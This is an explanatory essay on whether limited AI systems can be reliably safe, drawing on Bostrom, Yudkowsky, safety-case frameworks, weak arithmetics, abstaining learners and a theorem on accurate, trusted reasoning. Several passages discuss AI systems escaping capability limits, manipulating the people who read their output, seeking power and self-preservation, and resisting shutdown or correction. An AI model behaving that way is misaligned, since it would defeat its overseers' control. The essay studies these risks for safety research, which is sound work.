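# Can an AI Be Both Limited and Reliably Safe?

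## What "limited" and "safe" mean, and three questions about combining them

A limited AI is one designed to lack some capability, knowledge, scope of action or effort that a more general system would have. Many proposals for safe AI depend on building one. They reason that if an advanced AI is dangerous because of how much it can do, its designers might make it safe by having it do less. Critics reply that the limits would not hold, or that a system weak enough to be safe would be too weak to be worth having. They sometimes state these objections so briefly that "limited" and "reliably safe" sound contradictory.

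Something can be both limited and safe, and nobody who works on the subject denies this. A pocket calculator only adds, multiplies and takes square roots of numbers that fit its display. Within that range it is more reliable than any clerk, and it is harmless. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, grants the same point about AI in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022). He writes that people can already build AI systems that will not destroy the world, and that the hard part is to build one that is "safe and relevant". So the dispute must be about something narrower than whether anything can be both limited and safe, and identifying it requires care with both words.

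### Kinds of limit

Designers can limit a system in at least five ways. They can leave out a capability, as with a chess program that cannot write a letter. They can withhold knowledge, for example by training a chemistry model only on facts about peptides. They can restrict how it acts, for example by allowing it only to answer "yes" or "no" on a screen. They can give it a goal that takes a bounded amount of effort to complete, such as filling one cauldron with water. Or they can have it abstain outside a known range, as a calculator does when it shows an error if a number is too long for its display.

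The peptide example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he used the term "stunting" for any method that hampers the AI itself, such as running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory or narrowing its data. John Danaher explains Bostrom's dilemma in a summary for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. Too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software, but with too little the system can overcome its handicap. Withholding knowledge is also uncertain, because facts about peptides may bear on other fields in ways the designers have not noticed, and a very capable system might work out a good deal by deduction alone. Restricting the channel has a different weakness, since somebody has to read the screen and a clever system might manipulate that person. Bostrom allows that this would be harder if the system could answer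 only "yes" or "no".

Giving an AI a bounded goal limits its behaviour less than it seems to. *Task (AI goal)*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment (the problem of giving an AI the aims its designers intend), illustrates this with an example from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice. A broomstick gets a utility of 1 if a cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal is limited in space and time and has a highest possible score. Suppose, though, that the broomstick maximises *expected* utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full enough. Its cameras might be faulty, so that probability never quite reaches 1. If another bucket would raise it from 0.99 to 0.995, the plan with the extra bucket scores higher. There is always a slightly better plan that takes more work, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods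 the workshop.

Arbital suggests a different decision rule, under which the system accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. This limits the effort the goal calls for, which is a separate task from limiting what the system is for. But a plan that floods the workshop also passes the test, and the rule doesn't constrain the system's subprocesses, any one of which might still improve itself as far as possible.

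Abstention raises the least suspicion of the five. *Artificial Addition*, a 2007 parable by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes calculators that abstain. They consist of a table of sums for numbers up to one hundred, and they answer "Error: Outrange" when asked to add two hundred and two hundred. They can't do most arithmetic, but this never causes them to give a wrong sum.

### Kinds of safety

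A system is passively safe if it could not cause serious harm in any realistic setting, even if it tried. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a sponge. A system is safe by disposition if it could cause serious harm but would not. A safety guarantee is a justified claim, made before deployment, that a stated harm will not occur under stated conditions. Passive safety and a safe disposition are properties of the system, whereas a guarantee depends on what people can know about the system and its surroundings.

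Any of these can occur without the others. Consider a bank's customer-service assistant, and let the harm be that it empties a customer's account. In the first case, the assistant would do this if it could, because of a quirk in its training, but it can't compose a valid transfer order, and nobody at the bank has checked. The assistant is only passively safe with respect to this harm. In the second case, it can compose transfers but would never send a fraudulent one, and the bank's only evidence is a week of trials without problems. The assistant is safe by disposition, but the bank has no guarantee. In the third case, the assistant can empty accounts and would. The bank knows this, runs it on a machine with no connection to the payment system, and has engineers confirm that no order can get out. The bank now has a guarantee for that harm under those conditions, even though the assistant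 is neither passively safe nor well disposed. The guarantee lapses if someone moves the assistant to another machine.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, similarly sort the arguments a developer could offer a regulator. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, and in a trustworthiness argument, that it could cause one but will not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems grow stronger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early arguments will rest on inability and will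 fail once capabilities cross dangerous thresholds. The calculator is safe entirely because of inability. Much of the appeal of a limited AI is that it might keep the inability argument available for longer, and inability is by far the easiest of these claims to test.

Calling a system safe doesn't require certainty, but writers differ enormously over how much risk the word allows. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, during a period of deployment. Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, says he would accept a powerful system with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* adopts his figure, on the grounds that anyone who can get a really useful system below fifty per cent has probably solved most of the problem and could push the risk far lower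 with little further work. Even if that is right, the fifty per cent standard allows a probability five hundred times higher than the first, and of a far worse event, so two people who disagree about whether a system could be safe may have different numbers in mind.

"Understanding" is also ambiguous. Requiring a safe AI to understand what it is doing is different from requiring that we understand the AI. A calculator meets only the second requirement, because its engineers understand it completely but it has no grasp of what its sums are for. With a modern neural network, the position can be nearly the reverse. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, points out that the chess program AlphaZero plays as if it had a rule such as "control the center of the board", but nobody can look inside it and find that rule, only a vast set of numbers.

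### Why a limit might not last

Unlike the calculator, many of the systems at issue would pursue goals. Two ideas about such systems matter throughout the debate.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means serve very different goals. A machine that fetches coffee and a machine that proves theorems will both do better if they stay switched on and have more resources. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, hold that several arguments and case studies strongly suggest that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal the designers start from. If so, a goal-directed system has some reason to remove the limits placed on it. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* lists this as the first difficulty for the whole approach. Increasing its own powers helps a system with almost everything, so the designers would have to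 prevent it "all over the place".

An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it and shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Corrigibility would let people repair a limit that had begun to fail. But shutdown gets in the way of nearly any goal. *AGI Ruin* reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown without trying to cause it, and did not find one. Yudkowsky compares training a general system to be corrigible with training a competent arithmetician to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Both ideas concern systems that plan towards outcomes, and people dispute how far they apply to a system that only predicts or answers questions.

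### How the debate developed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary. It separated capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from "motivation selection", which *Capability control method*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes as attempts to restrict what an AI wants to do. Bostrom's capability control methods were boxing (sealing the system off), incentives, stunting, and tripwires that shut the system down if it crosses a set line. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, objected that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay the problem, because somebody else may build an AI without them. The guide added that this view might be too pessimistic. Between about 2015 and 2017, Yudkowsky developed a more constructive version on Arbital. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence,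 or AGI (a system competent across most of what people can do), that carries out human orders of limited scope and can consult its user as it works. It need only be as powerful as its tasks require. According to the page, limiting an AI in this way might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. Yudkowsky also warned during this period that abilities do not come in separate modules, such as one for thinking about cars and another for planes, that a designer could set at different levels.

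Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky argued over this at length in a September 2021 online chat. Ngo thought that people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to act on it, and that such systems could help with alignment before anything more dangerous arrived. His later write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, begins by observing that AIs far less general than people had expected solved chess and other "grand challenges". Yudkowsky answered that abilities which look separate have more in common than their names suggest. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he added that no system weak enough to be passively safe could stop other people from building a lethal one. Interest in restricted systems has continued. Bengio and colleagues list narrow knowledge, a small scope of action and a short planning horizon as ways to reduce the danger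 of an AI agent, and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in it. The same winter, Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejected a related plan, in which developers would first build an AI expert in the narrower field of AI research and have it solve alignment for them.

### Three questions

Someone who says "you can't have a safe weak AI" might be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

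The claim might be that no possible system is both weak and safe, but the calculator is a counterexample. In harder cases, a generally competent system has a limit that seems to clash with its other abilities. Even there, Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, probably doesn't want to claim a contradiction. *AGI Ruin* says in its preamble that none of its difficulties is about "anything being impossible in principle". In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky remarks that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future one could write a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

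More often, the sentence means that existing training methods would not produce a powerful system with the intended limit, or would produce one that lost the limit after more training or in unfamiliar situations. The calculator is not evidence about this claim, because engineers designed each of its circuits instead of training it, and it is limited because they put nothing else in. Whether the claim is true depends on how learned abilities spread from one task to another, and on whether a disposition that held in tests continues to hold outside them.

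The sentence can also be a claim about usefulness, that an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak for the job. Whether that is true depends on the job. A calculator is enough for adding up a bill, but it is useless for the job Yudkowsky has in mind, a "pivotal act", which is a large action that would stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers smaller jobs, including alignment research, convincing demonstrations of the risks, and patching security holes before a dangerous AI can exploit them. He guesses that limited systems "might get us pretty far" but that unlimited ones will eventually be more powerful, so a lot depends on how long developers are willing to hold back.

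If the combination were inconsistent, no training could produce it and no such system could be useful, so the other two questions would be settled. But a negative answer to either of those questions would not show that the combination is inconsistent. Training can produce a chess program, which is limited and harmless but no help with a pivotal act. A system built from Yudkowsky's imaginary textbook might be safe and extremely useful even though no present training method would produce it. An optimist who points to the calculator and a pessimist who points to the pivotal act can therefore both be right.

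## Smaller systems that are reliable throughout: weak arithmetics and abstention

The calculator is both limited and safe, but it is too simple to show whether a limit can make a system more reliable. Formal arithmetic shows that it can. Logicians can remove one ability from a system of arithmetic and prove exactly what the system loses and gains. In some cases, it gains a kind of reliability that the fuller system cannot have.

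### Arithmetic without multiplication

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all precise enough for a machine to check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is decidable if a mechanical procedure can determine whether the system proves any given statement.

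Presburger arithmetic has all of these properties. Mojżesz Presburger introduced it in 1929 as a theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. One of its theorems is that every number is even or odd, that is, equal to x + x or x + x + 1 for some x. A computer can in principle work out whether each statement in the theory's language is true, with no difficult region where it gives wrong answers or none.

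Presburger arithmetic can express less than ordinary arithmetic. Its language allows multiplication by a fixed number, since 3x is short for x + x + x, but not multiplication of one unknown by another, so it cannot express that a number is prime or that it is a square. The sets of numbers it can define are exactly those that eventually settle into a repeating pattern, as the multiples of 7 do and the primes do not. In the worst case, the time needed to decide whether a statement is true grows at least doubly exponentially with the statement's length, so a guaranteed answer can come too late to be useful. Still, the theory has practical uses. Most calculations of where an item sits in a computer's memory need only addition and multiplication by constants, and program-checking software has made use of this since the late 1970s.

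Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has addition, multiplication and a principle of induction. It can express primes, squares and much more, but it is neither complete nor decidable. The reason is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms and no induction, already has enough. Adding such a statement as an axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has an undecided statement of its own.

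A theory can be incomplete without being wrong. Mathematicians generally take every theorem of Peano arithmetic to be true, but the theory neither proves nor refutes some statements. If we count those as abstentions, Peano arithmetic is perfectly accurate with less than full coverage. Presburger arithmetic is also perfectly accurate, and it covers every statement in its smaller language. Peano arithmetic has the further problem of being undecidable, so someone who has searched a long time for a proof can't always find out whether one exists.

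Removing more abilities from a system doesn't necessarily make it more reliable; the effect depends on which abilities are removed and which remain. Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of multiplication alone, for the positive whole numbers, is complete. The theory of addition alone is also complete. Incompleteness arises only when the two operations are combined, which nobody would have discovered by examining each one separately. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the corresponding theory of the real numbers, with both operations, is complete and decidable. There are far more real numbers than whole numbers, but this theory avoids incompleteness because its language cannot single out the whole numbers among the reals.

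### Systems that can prove their own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Dan Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, describes systems that avoid this result by giving something up. He calls a system self-justifying, relative to a method of deduction, if it is consistent and can prove that the method yields no contradiction from its axioms.

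The first requirement is easy to meet. One adds an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one. But such an axiom usually makes the system inconsistent, through the kind of self-reference that Gödel used. Willard avoids this by weakening what the system can prove about how numbers grow. Ordinary arithmetic has axioms stating that every number has a successor and that every two numbers have a sum and a product. Logicians describe the last axiom by calling multiplication a total function. Some of Willard's systems keep the axioms for successors and sums but drop the one for products. They can then prove their own consistency under a proof method called semantic tableaux, which establishes a statement by breaking its negation into parts until every branch contains a contradiction.

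Systems that give up the product axiom can't prove that a product always exists, but they can still express and prove facts about multiplication. They define the relation "x times y is z" through division, and can prove that if x times y is z then so is y times x. Many can prove every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has the form "for all numbers, such-and-such holds", where a finite calculation could check each case. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that these tableau systems are also compatible with treating a generalised form of floating-point multiplication, the rounded multiplication computers use, as total, although they cannot treat whole-number multiplication that way.

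Willard's systems prove their own consistency only for restricted methods of proof. Tableau proofs can't freely reuse earlier results as lemmas, which mathematicians do all the time. Willard's construction still works if the method permits lemmas of the simple "for all numbers" form or their negations. The system then proves that no statement of this form can be derived along with its negation. If the method permits lemmas one step more complex, the self-proof becomes impossible even without the product axiom. A system must also give up the axioms for sums and successors to get a self-proof for the ordinary textbook method of deduction, which allows unrestricted lemmas. Willard describes these boundaries as nearly the best possible. His systems also remain incomplete, because no procedure can separate all the true "for all numbers" statements from the false ones.

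A system's proof of its own consistency doesn't by itself make the system more trustworthy. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, and in Willard's systems the proof is trivial because the consistency claim is one of the axioms. The reassurance comes from a separate theorem, proved from outside the systems, that his construction produces a consistent system whenever the axioms he starts from are true of the whole numbers. He regards this as the hardest part of the work. He claims only that the systems have a "fragmentary knowledge" of their consistency, and he thinks the classic theorems settle at least 90 per cent of what the mathematician David Hilbert had asked about proving arithmetic consistent. Still, Willard's systems show that a smaller system can have a precisely stated kind of guarantee about itself that many larger systems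 can't have.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Logicians choose the limits of Presburger arithmetic, but a machine that learns from examples has to find out where its own competence ends, and it may pass that point without detecting it. Researchers in learning theory have studied this problem since at least the 1950s, under names such as selective prediction. A selective predictor combines a rule that gives answers with a rule that decides when to answer. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is its average error on those cases. A predictor that always abstains has no risk, so a useful guarantee must limit abstention as well as risk.

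Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, made both demands explicit. Their learner produces a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if the program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". It is "probably almost always useful" if, with high probability, the program answers "I don't know" on only a small fraction of cases. Their example is the tax authorities' definition of a dependant. A taxpayer's program might answer "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. Such a case hardly ever arises, and if it did, that answer would be better than a misclassification.

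Their method learns a complicated rule in pieces, with a teacher who labels examples for one piece at a time. For each piece, the learner keeps every simple formula that fits the examples so far, and it relies on the result only where all these formulas agree. The teacher is essential because, on standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can learn arbitrary rules of this kind from labelled examples of the finished rule alone, even if it may make occasional mistakes. So the method's reliability depends on somebody who already understands how the rule breaks down into parts.

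Rivest and Sloan measured usefulness over cases drawn from a fixed source, an assumption that fits poorly when an agent's own choices determine which cases it meets next. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a stricter standard called KWIK learning, in which an adversary may choose every case. The learner must be accurate whenever it answers, apart from a small chance that the whole run fails, and there is a fixed limit on how often it may abstain. After each abstention, it receives the correct answer or a noisy observation of it.

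One of their examples is a bar with ten regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either of them is. An owner who memorised outcomes might have to see all 1,024 possible groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The owner can keep a list of the assignments that fit what has happened so far, and predict only when all of them give the same answer. Otherwise the owner abstains, and the outcome then rules out at least one assignment. The owner therefore abstains at most 89 times and is never wrong.

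Abstaining can improve an agent's choices as well as its accuracy. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who can take any of three routes and learns the cost of each stretch only by crossing it. A learner that fits a plausible formula to the costs of the middle route may conclude that this route is the cheapest and take it forever, although it costs 13 and another route costs 12. A learner that separates the costs it can deduce from those it can't will notice that it doesn't know the cost of one stretch of the better route, and will try that route.

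A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. Suppose a rule is satisfied only when certain conditions, out of n yes-or-no conditions, all hold. A learner that is allowed to guess can learn the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 conditions, that means at most 41 mistakes versus about a million abstentions. The guesser is preferable when mistakes do little harm, but the million abstentions might be worth it if a single mistake could be catastrophic and somebody can supply the answers.

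### Perfect accuracy on an unknown cut-off

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked how much coverage a learner can have if its risk must be exactly zero, which they called perfect learning. As in the bar, their strategy is to keep all the rules that fit the examples and answer only where those rules all agree. They proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero risk has greater coverage.

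For example, suppose an unknown cut-off t lies between 0 and 1, with positive cases above it and negative cases below. The learner receives m examples, drawn uniformly from the interval and labelled without error. Let a be the largest negative example and b the smallest positive one. The learner answers "negative" up to a and "positive" from b onwards, and abstains in between. It cannot make a mistake, because t must lie between a and b, and every cut-off in that gap gives the same answers outside it.

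The average width of the gap around t is the sum of the average distances to the nearest example on each side. The nearest example to the right is more than a distance u away only if all m examples miss a stretch of length u, which happens with probability (1 − u)^m. Adding this up over all values of u gives an average distance of 1/(m + 1), less a correction that is negligible unless t is close to 1. The same argument applies on the left, so the learner abstains on about 2/(m + 1) of cases, which is 2 per cent with 99 examples and 0.2 per cent with 999. This is about twice the average length of the m + 1 gaps into which the examples divide the interval, because a fixed point is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one.

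This system therefore has partial knowledge, full reliability and almost full coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved something similar for any finite list of candidate rules, with abstentions that shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, they showed that no general coverage guarantee is possible. For example, the rule might be a straight line dividing a plane, with all the cases on a circle. Even if every example is positive, a line could still separate the next point on the circle from all the others, so the learner can't rule out that the point is negative and must abstain on every new case. For some other arrangements of the data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, they proved a useful guarantee. The test for when to abstain is easy to run even for straight lines. The learner adds the new case to its examples, once as positive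 and once as negative, and abstains if each version can be fitted by some line.

### A true rule outside the learner's list

All these guarantees assume that the true rule is among the candidates. Suppose the cut-off is 0.4, but cases between 0.700 and 0.705 are also negative, so no single cut-off fits. With 99 examples, the probability that none falls in the narrow band is 0.995 to the power 99, or about 61 per cent. In that case, the examples are the same as they would be with an ordinary cut-off at 0.4. The learner abstains near 0.4, where caution is appropriate, but answers "positive" throughout the band. Those answers are all wrong, and nothing in the learner's behaviour distinguishes them from its correct ones.

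If an example falls in the band, no cut-off fits the data and the learner can report that its assumption was false. More examples make this more likely, and with 999 the chance that they all miss the band is below 1 per cent. But they could still all miss a narrower band, and arithmetic with a single false sum would be an extreme case of this. Li and colleagues say in their definition that the learner's answers need not be accurate if the true rule is outside the list.

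The undetected error is small on average. Half a per cent of uniformly drawn cases fall in the band, so a test on 100 fresh cases drawn the same way would find no mistake about three times in five. That might be good enough for a spam filter, but a low average gives little assurance if somebody else chooses the cases, or if the learner moves to a setting where most of them come from the band. In the terms of the previous section, a safety guarantee of this kind has to list "the true rule is a cut-off" among its stated conditions, and the examples can refute that condition but cannot confirm it.

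This matters because people have proposed using abstention in alignment. *Reliable prediction*, a page on an alignment wiki, considers an AI that predicts how humans would answer questions. It suggests using the predictions only where they can be expected to be reliable and collecting human answers elsewhere, and it names KWIK learning as one approach. But the true rule would then be whatever process produces human answers, and nobody has a list of candidates known to contain it.

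### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that a system with a certain kind of reliability must always leave unanswered some question that people can answer. Making such a system more capable might reduce these problems by making abstention rare, but it could not eliminate abstention. Their theorem uses three definitions.

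- An AI system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain on any problem.
- It is trusted by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance greater than zero of solving it too.

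The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The proof uses the task of checking whether a computer program always stops. A program that does is called well-behaved. An AI system, A, examines programs and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest version, A always stops and always gives the same output for the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that runs A on G's own code. G then loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

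Now suppose A is accurate. It can't output "well-behaved" for G, because G would then loop forever and the claim would be false. So A outputs something else, and G stops, which makes G well-behaved. Outputting "not well-behaved" would therefore also be false, so A has to abstain. But anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G is well-behaved. That person has solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A does not have human-level reasoning.

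The full proof covers systems that use randomness or might run forever. In that version, instead of running A, G takes as input another program P and a purported record of A's computation on P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", G runs P on the same input and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise G stops. If A could ever give G that verdict, a valid record of that computation would exist, and G, given its own code and that record, would have to return an output different from its own.

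Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to problems with a time limit, including planning and whether one point in a finite network can be reached from another. For any size T, they construct a network in which an accurate, trusted system must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps, even though a proof of a few lines shows that the point is unreachable. If T is astronomically large, no real computer could do the search, but a person who trusts the system could prove the point unreachable in a minute. The same construction works for whether a program ever enters a harmful state and, as with Rice's theorem, for any non-trivial property of what programs do.

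### How much depends on self-reference and trust

The problem A fails to solve concerns G, a program built from A's own code. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that call the AI examining them may not be far-fetched once AI systems are in general use. One could train a successor to A that recognises G as well-behaved, but a new program built from the successor's code would defeat the successor. Two different systems might each handle the program that defeats the other, but a program that consults both, and loops if either calls it well-behaved, would defeat the pair.

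This is very different from a weakness in medical diagnosis, for example. A system that matched people on everything except programs of this sort would easily count as "human-level" in the usual sense. But Panigrahy and Sharan's definition requires it to match them on every problem, and the theorem depends on that requirement.

When a person proves that G is well-behaved, the proof assumes that A is accurate, so the conclusion is only as secure as that assumption. If A has merely passed a week of tests, the "provably correct solution" rests on an assumption that might be false. A could reason the same way and announce that if it is accurate, then G is well-behaved, but it can't give the verdict that G is well-behaved without making that verdict false. The person's advantage is that G doesn't consult the person, not that the person has some insight A lacks. If a program instead consulted an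 accurate and trusted human expert in the same way, she would be unable to give the right verdict on it, while an onlooker or an AI could.

For the same reason, the theorem is much weaker than a well-known argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They held that humans can see the truth of Gödel's unprovable statements, and that human minds can therefore do something no machine can. A central objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, so they may not be able to see that these statements are true. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection by explicitly assuming that the AI is sound, instead of assuming that humans are. Their conclusion therefore applies only to systems that are accurate and trusted, and they say their goal is not to argue for strict human superiority.

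Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version that doesn't require perfect accuracy. A only has to be calibrated, which they define by how often A gives an answer when run repeatedly on the same program. If A outputs "halts" with some probability p greater than zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The new G runs A on G's own code many times to estimate whether p is above one half. If it seems to be, G loops forever, and otherwise it stops. When p is above one half, G halts at most 1 per cent of the time, which is too rarely for A to be calibrated. When p is positive but below one half, G halts at least 99 per cent of the time, which is too often. When p is exactly one half, the comparison seldom finishes, and G halts at most 10 per cent of the time, which is again too rarely. So A must never output "halts", although G does halt at least 99 per cent of the time. Panigrahy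 and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain. Strictly, their tolerance of 0.25 would also let A answer "does not halt" occasionally, but this would hardly make A more useful.

The calibrated version shows that the result holds even if answers may be uncertain, but not that it holds if a system may occasionally be wrong. Calibration usually means that about 70 per cent of the events a forecaster gives a 70 per cent probability occur. A forecaster could meet that standard and still be badly wrong about one peculiar program. Panigrahy and Sharan instead require the match to hold for each program separately. A system that gave a false verdict on G and correct ones everywhere else would violate both of their standards, though most people would still call it extremely reliable.

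The theorem implies that a system which is never wrong, and which people trust never to be wrong, must be limited in the sense that it abstains on some problems those people can solve. It gives no reason to think that a limited system must be unreliable.

### Language models and the edge of their competence

A large language model is very different from the learner with the cut-off. Nobody has a list of candidate rules for "a correct answer to a question in English", and a neural network doesn't keep track of every rule that fits its training data. Developers usually have a system answer when a confidence score is high enough and abstain otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that applying a threshold to confidence scores in this way doesn't produce the best rule for perfect learning. A threshold would be ideal if the scores ranked every case by its true chance of being answered correctly.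 Some existing selective predictors come close to that ranking, but others fall well short.

Evidence suggests that language models have some self-knowledge, but that it is poor. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, cite research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases. They propose improving this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and hope that a little extra data will be enough to teach a model what it knows. The one-in-five figure includes both attempts at tasks the model can't do, which produce errors, and refusals of tasks it could have done, which only reduce coverage.

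Suppose a model can do 80 out of 100 tasks. It misjudges whether it can do a task for a fifth of those 80 and a fifth of the other 20, so it attempts 64 of the tasks it can do and 4 of those it can't. Its error rate on the tasks it attempts is about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if it attempted everything. However, it declines 16 tasks it would have done correctly, and its 4 failures look just like its successes. If all 20 misjudgments were instead unnecessary refusals, it would make no errors.

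People also can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to find the dangerous region. Panigrahy and Sharan note that many chess engines far stronger than any human struggle to evaluate certain positions that human experts find relatively easy. They attribute this to the engines' narrow approach and expect a human-level system to handle such positions. Until then, a person who checked only the positions that looked hard would miss these failures. The cut-off learner is safe to use because its doubtful cases all lie in one gap that anyone can see. A chess engine's weak spots have no such boundary, and a language model whose self-assessments are wrong in a fifth of cases can't be relied on to mark one.

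## An exception inside a general competence: the 222 + 222 = 555 argument

Some proposals for safe AI require designers to deliberately create a gap in an ability that works everywhere else, unlike a chess engine's weak spots, which are accidental. The AI would plan well about everything else but never plan to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky uses the example of 222 + 222 = 555 to argue that such a gap would probably not last.

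The example comes from item 24 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky describes two ways to make a very capable AI safe. One is to give it exactly the aims people would have on full reflection, so that it needs no supervision. He thinks this is far too complicated to get right on the first try. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which accepts correction even though it doesn't want exactly what people want. He finds this somewhat less hopeless, but still "lethally unworkable". He compares it to getting a system that has learned the common core of arithmetic from many problems to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. Training might achieve this for problems like those in the training set, but he expects the exception to break on problems far outside it.

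Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI capable of a pivotal act must succeed in situations very different from its training, because nobody can safely rehearse the dangerous ones.
2. It can succeed there only if it has learned a coherent core of general reasoning.
3. For almost any goal, that core recommends staying switched on and keeping resources, so corrigibility goes against it.
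4. Training can produce exceptions to what the core recommends, but they are likely to break far from the training cases.
5. So an AI that was corrigible in training will probably not be corrigible when it does the work people built it for.

### What it takes for 222 + 222 to equal 555

By the ordinary laws of addition, 222 + 222 is 444. If it is also 555, then 444 = 555, and subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111. This contradicts Peano's axioms, because 111 comes directly after 110 and one of the axioms states that zero does not come directly after any number. One can prove anything from a contradiction, so a system that reasoned strictly from these axioms and the false sum could prove every statement about numbers.

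The equation 222 + 222 = 555 is true in some other arithmetics, such as arithmetic modulo 111. This works like a clock with 111 hours, numbered 0 to 110. On this clock, 222 and 555 are both whole numbers of turns, so they bring the hand back to 0 and the equation means 0 + 0 = 0. Arithmetic modulo 111 is consistent and keeps the usual laws of addition, but anyone who used it to count money couldn't tell 112 coins from one.

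We can confine the damage to large numbers if we give up the rule that lets us subtract the same amount from both sides of an equation. The numbers up to 443 stay as they are, and counting then runs in a loop from 444 to 554 and back to 444. Every sum with a total below 444 still comes out right, and it still doesn't matter how one groups the numbers in a longer sum. However, 444 and 555 are now the same number, and so are 445 and 556, 446 and 557, and so on without end. This is the least damage possible if grouping is not to matter, because adding 1 to both sides of a false equation always produces another false equation.

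The remaining option is to change one sum and nothing else. The result is a consistent function, which a programmer could write in two lines, but it is no longer addition. (222 + 221) + 1 is 443 + 1, or 444, but 222 + (221 + 1) is 222 + 222, or 555. A bank that used this function would lose money to any customer who noticed. A customer with a balance of 222 could deposit another 222, see the balance rise to 555, withdraw 333 and repeat, gaining 111 each time.

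Random testing might well miss the changed sum, just as it could miss the narrow band of wrong answers in the cut-off example. Only one of the million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 gives a wrong answer, so even a million randomly chosen tests would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

The philosopher Saul Kripke used a similar function in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined "quus" to give the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and to give 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both functions. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that this person meant plus all along. His puzzle is about meaning, but a machine that learns from examples raises a practical version of it. A finite set of sums always fits many rules, so the rule the machine learns depends on which kinds of rule its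 training favours. Yudkowsky expects that any training that produces great generality will favour plus, even if the examples include one sum that fits only a patched version of plus.

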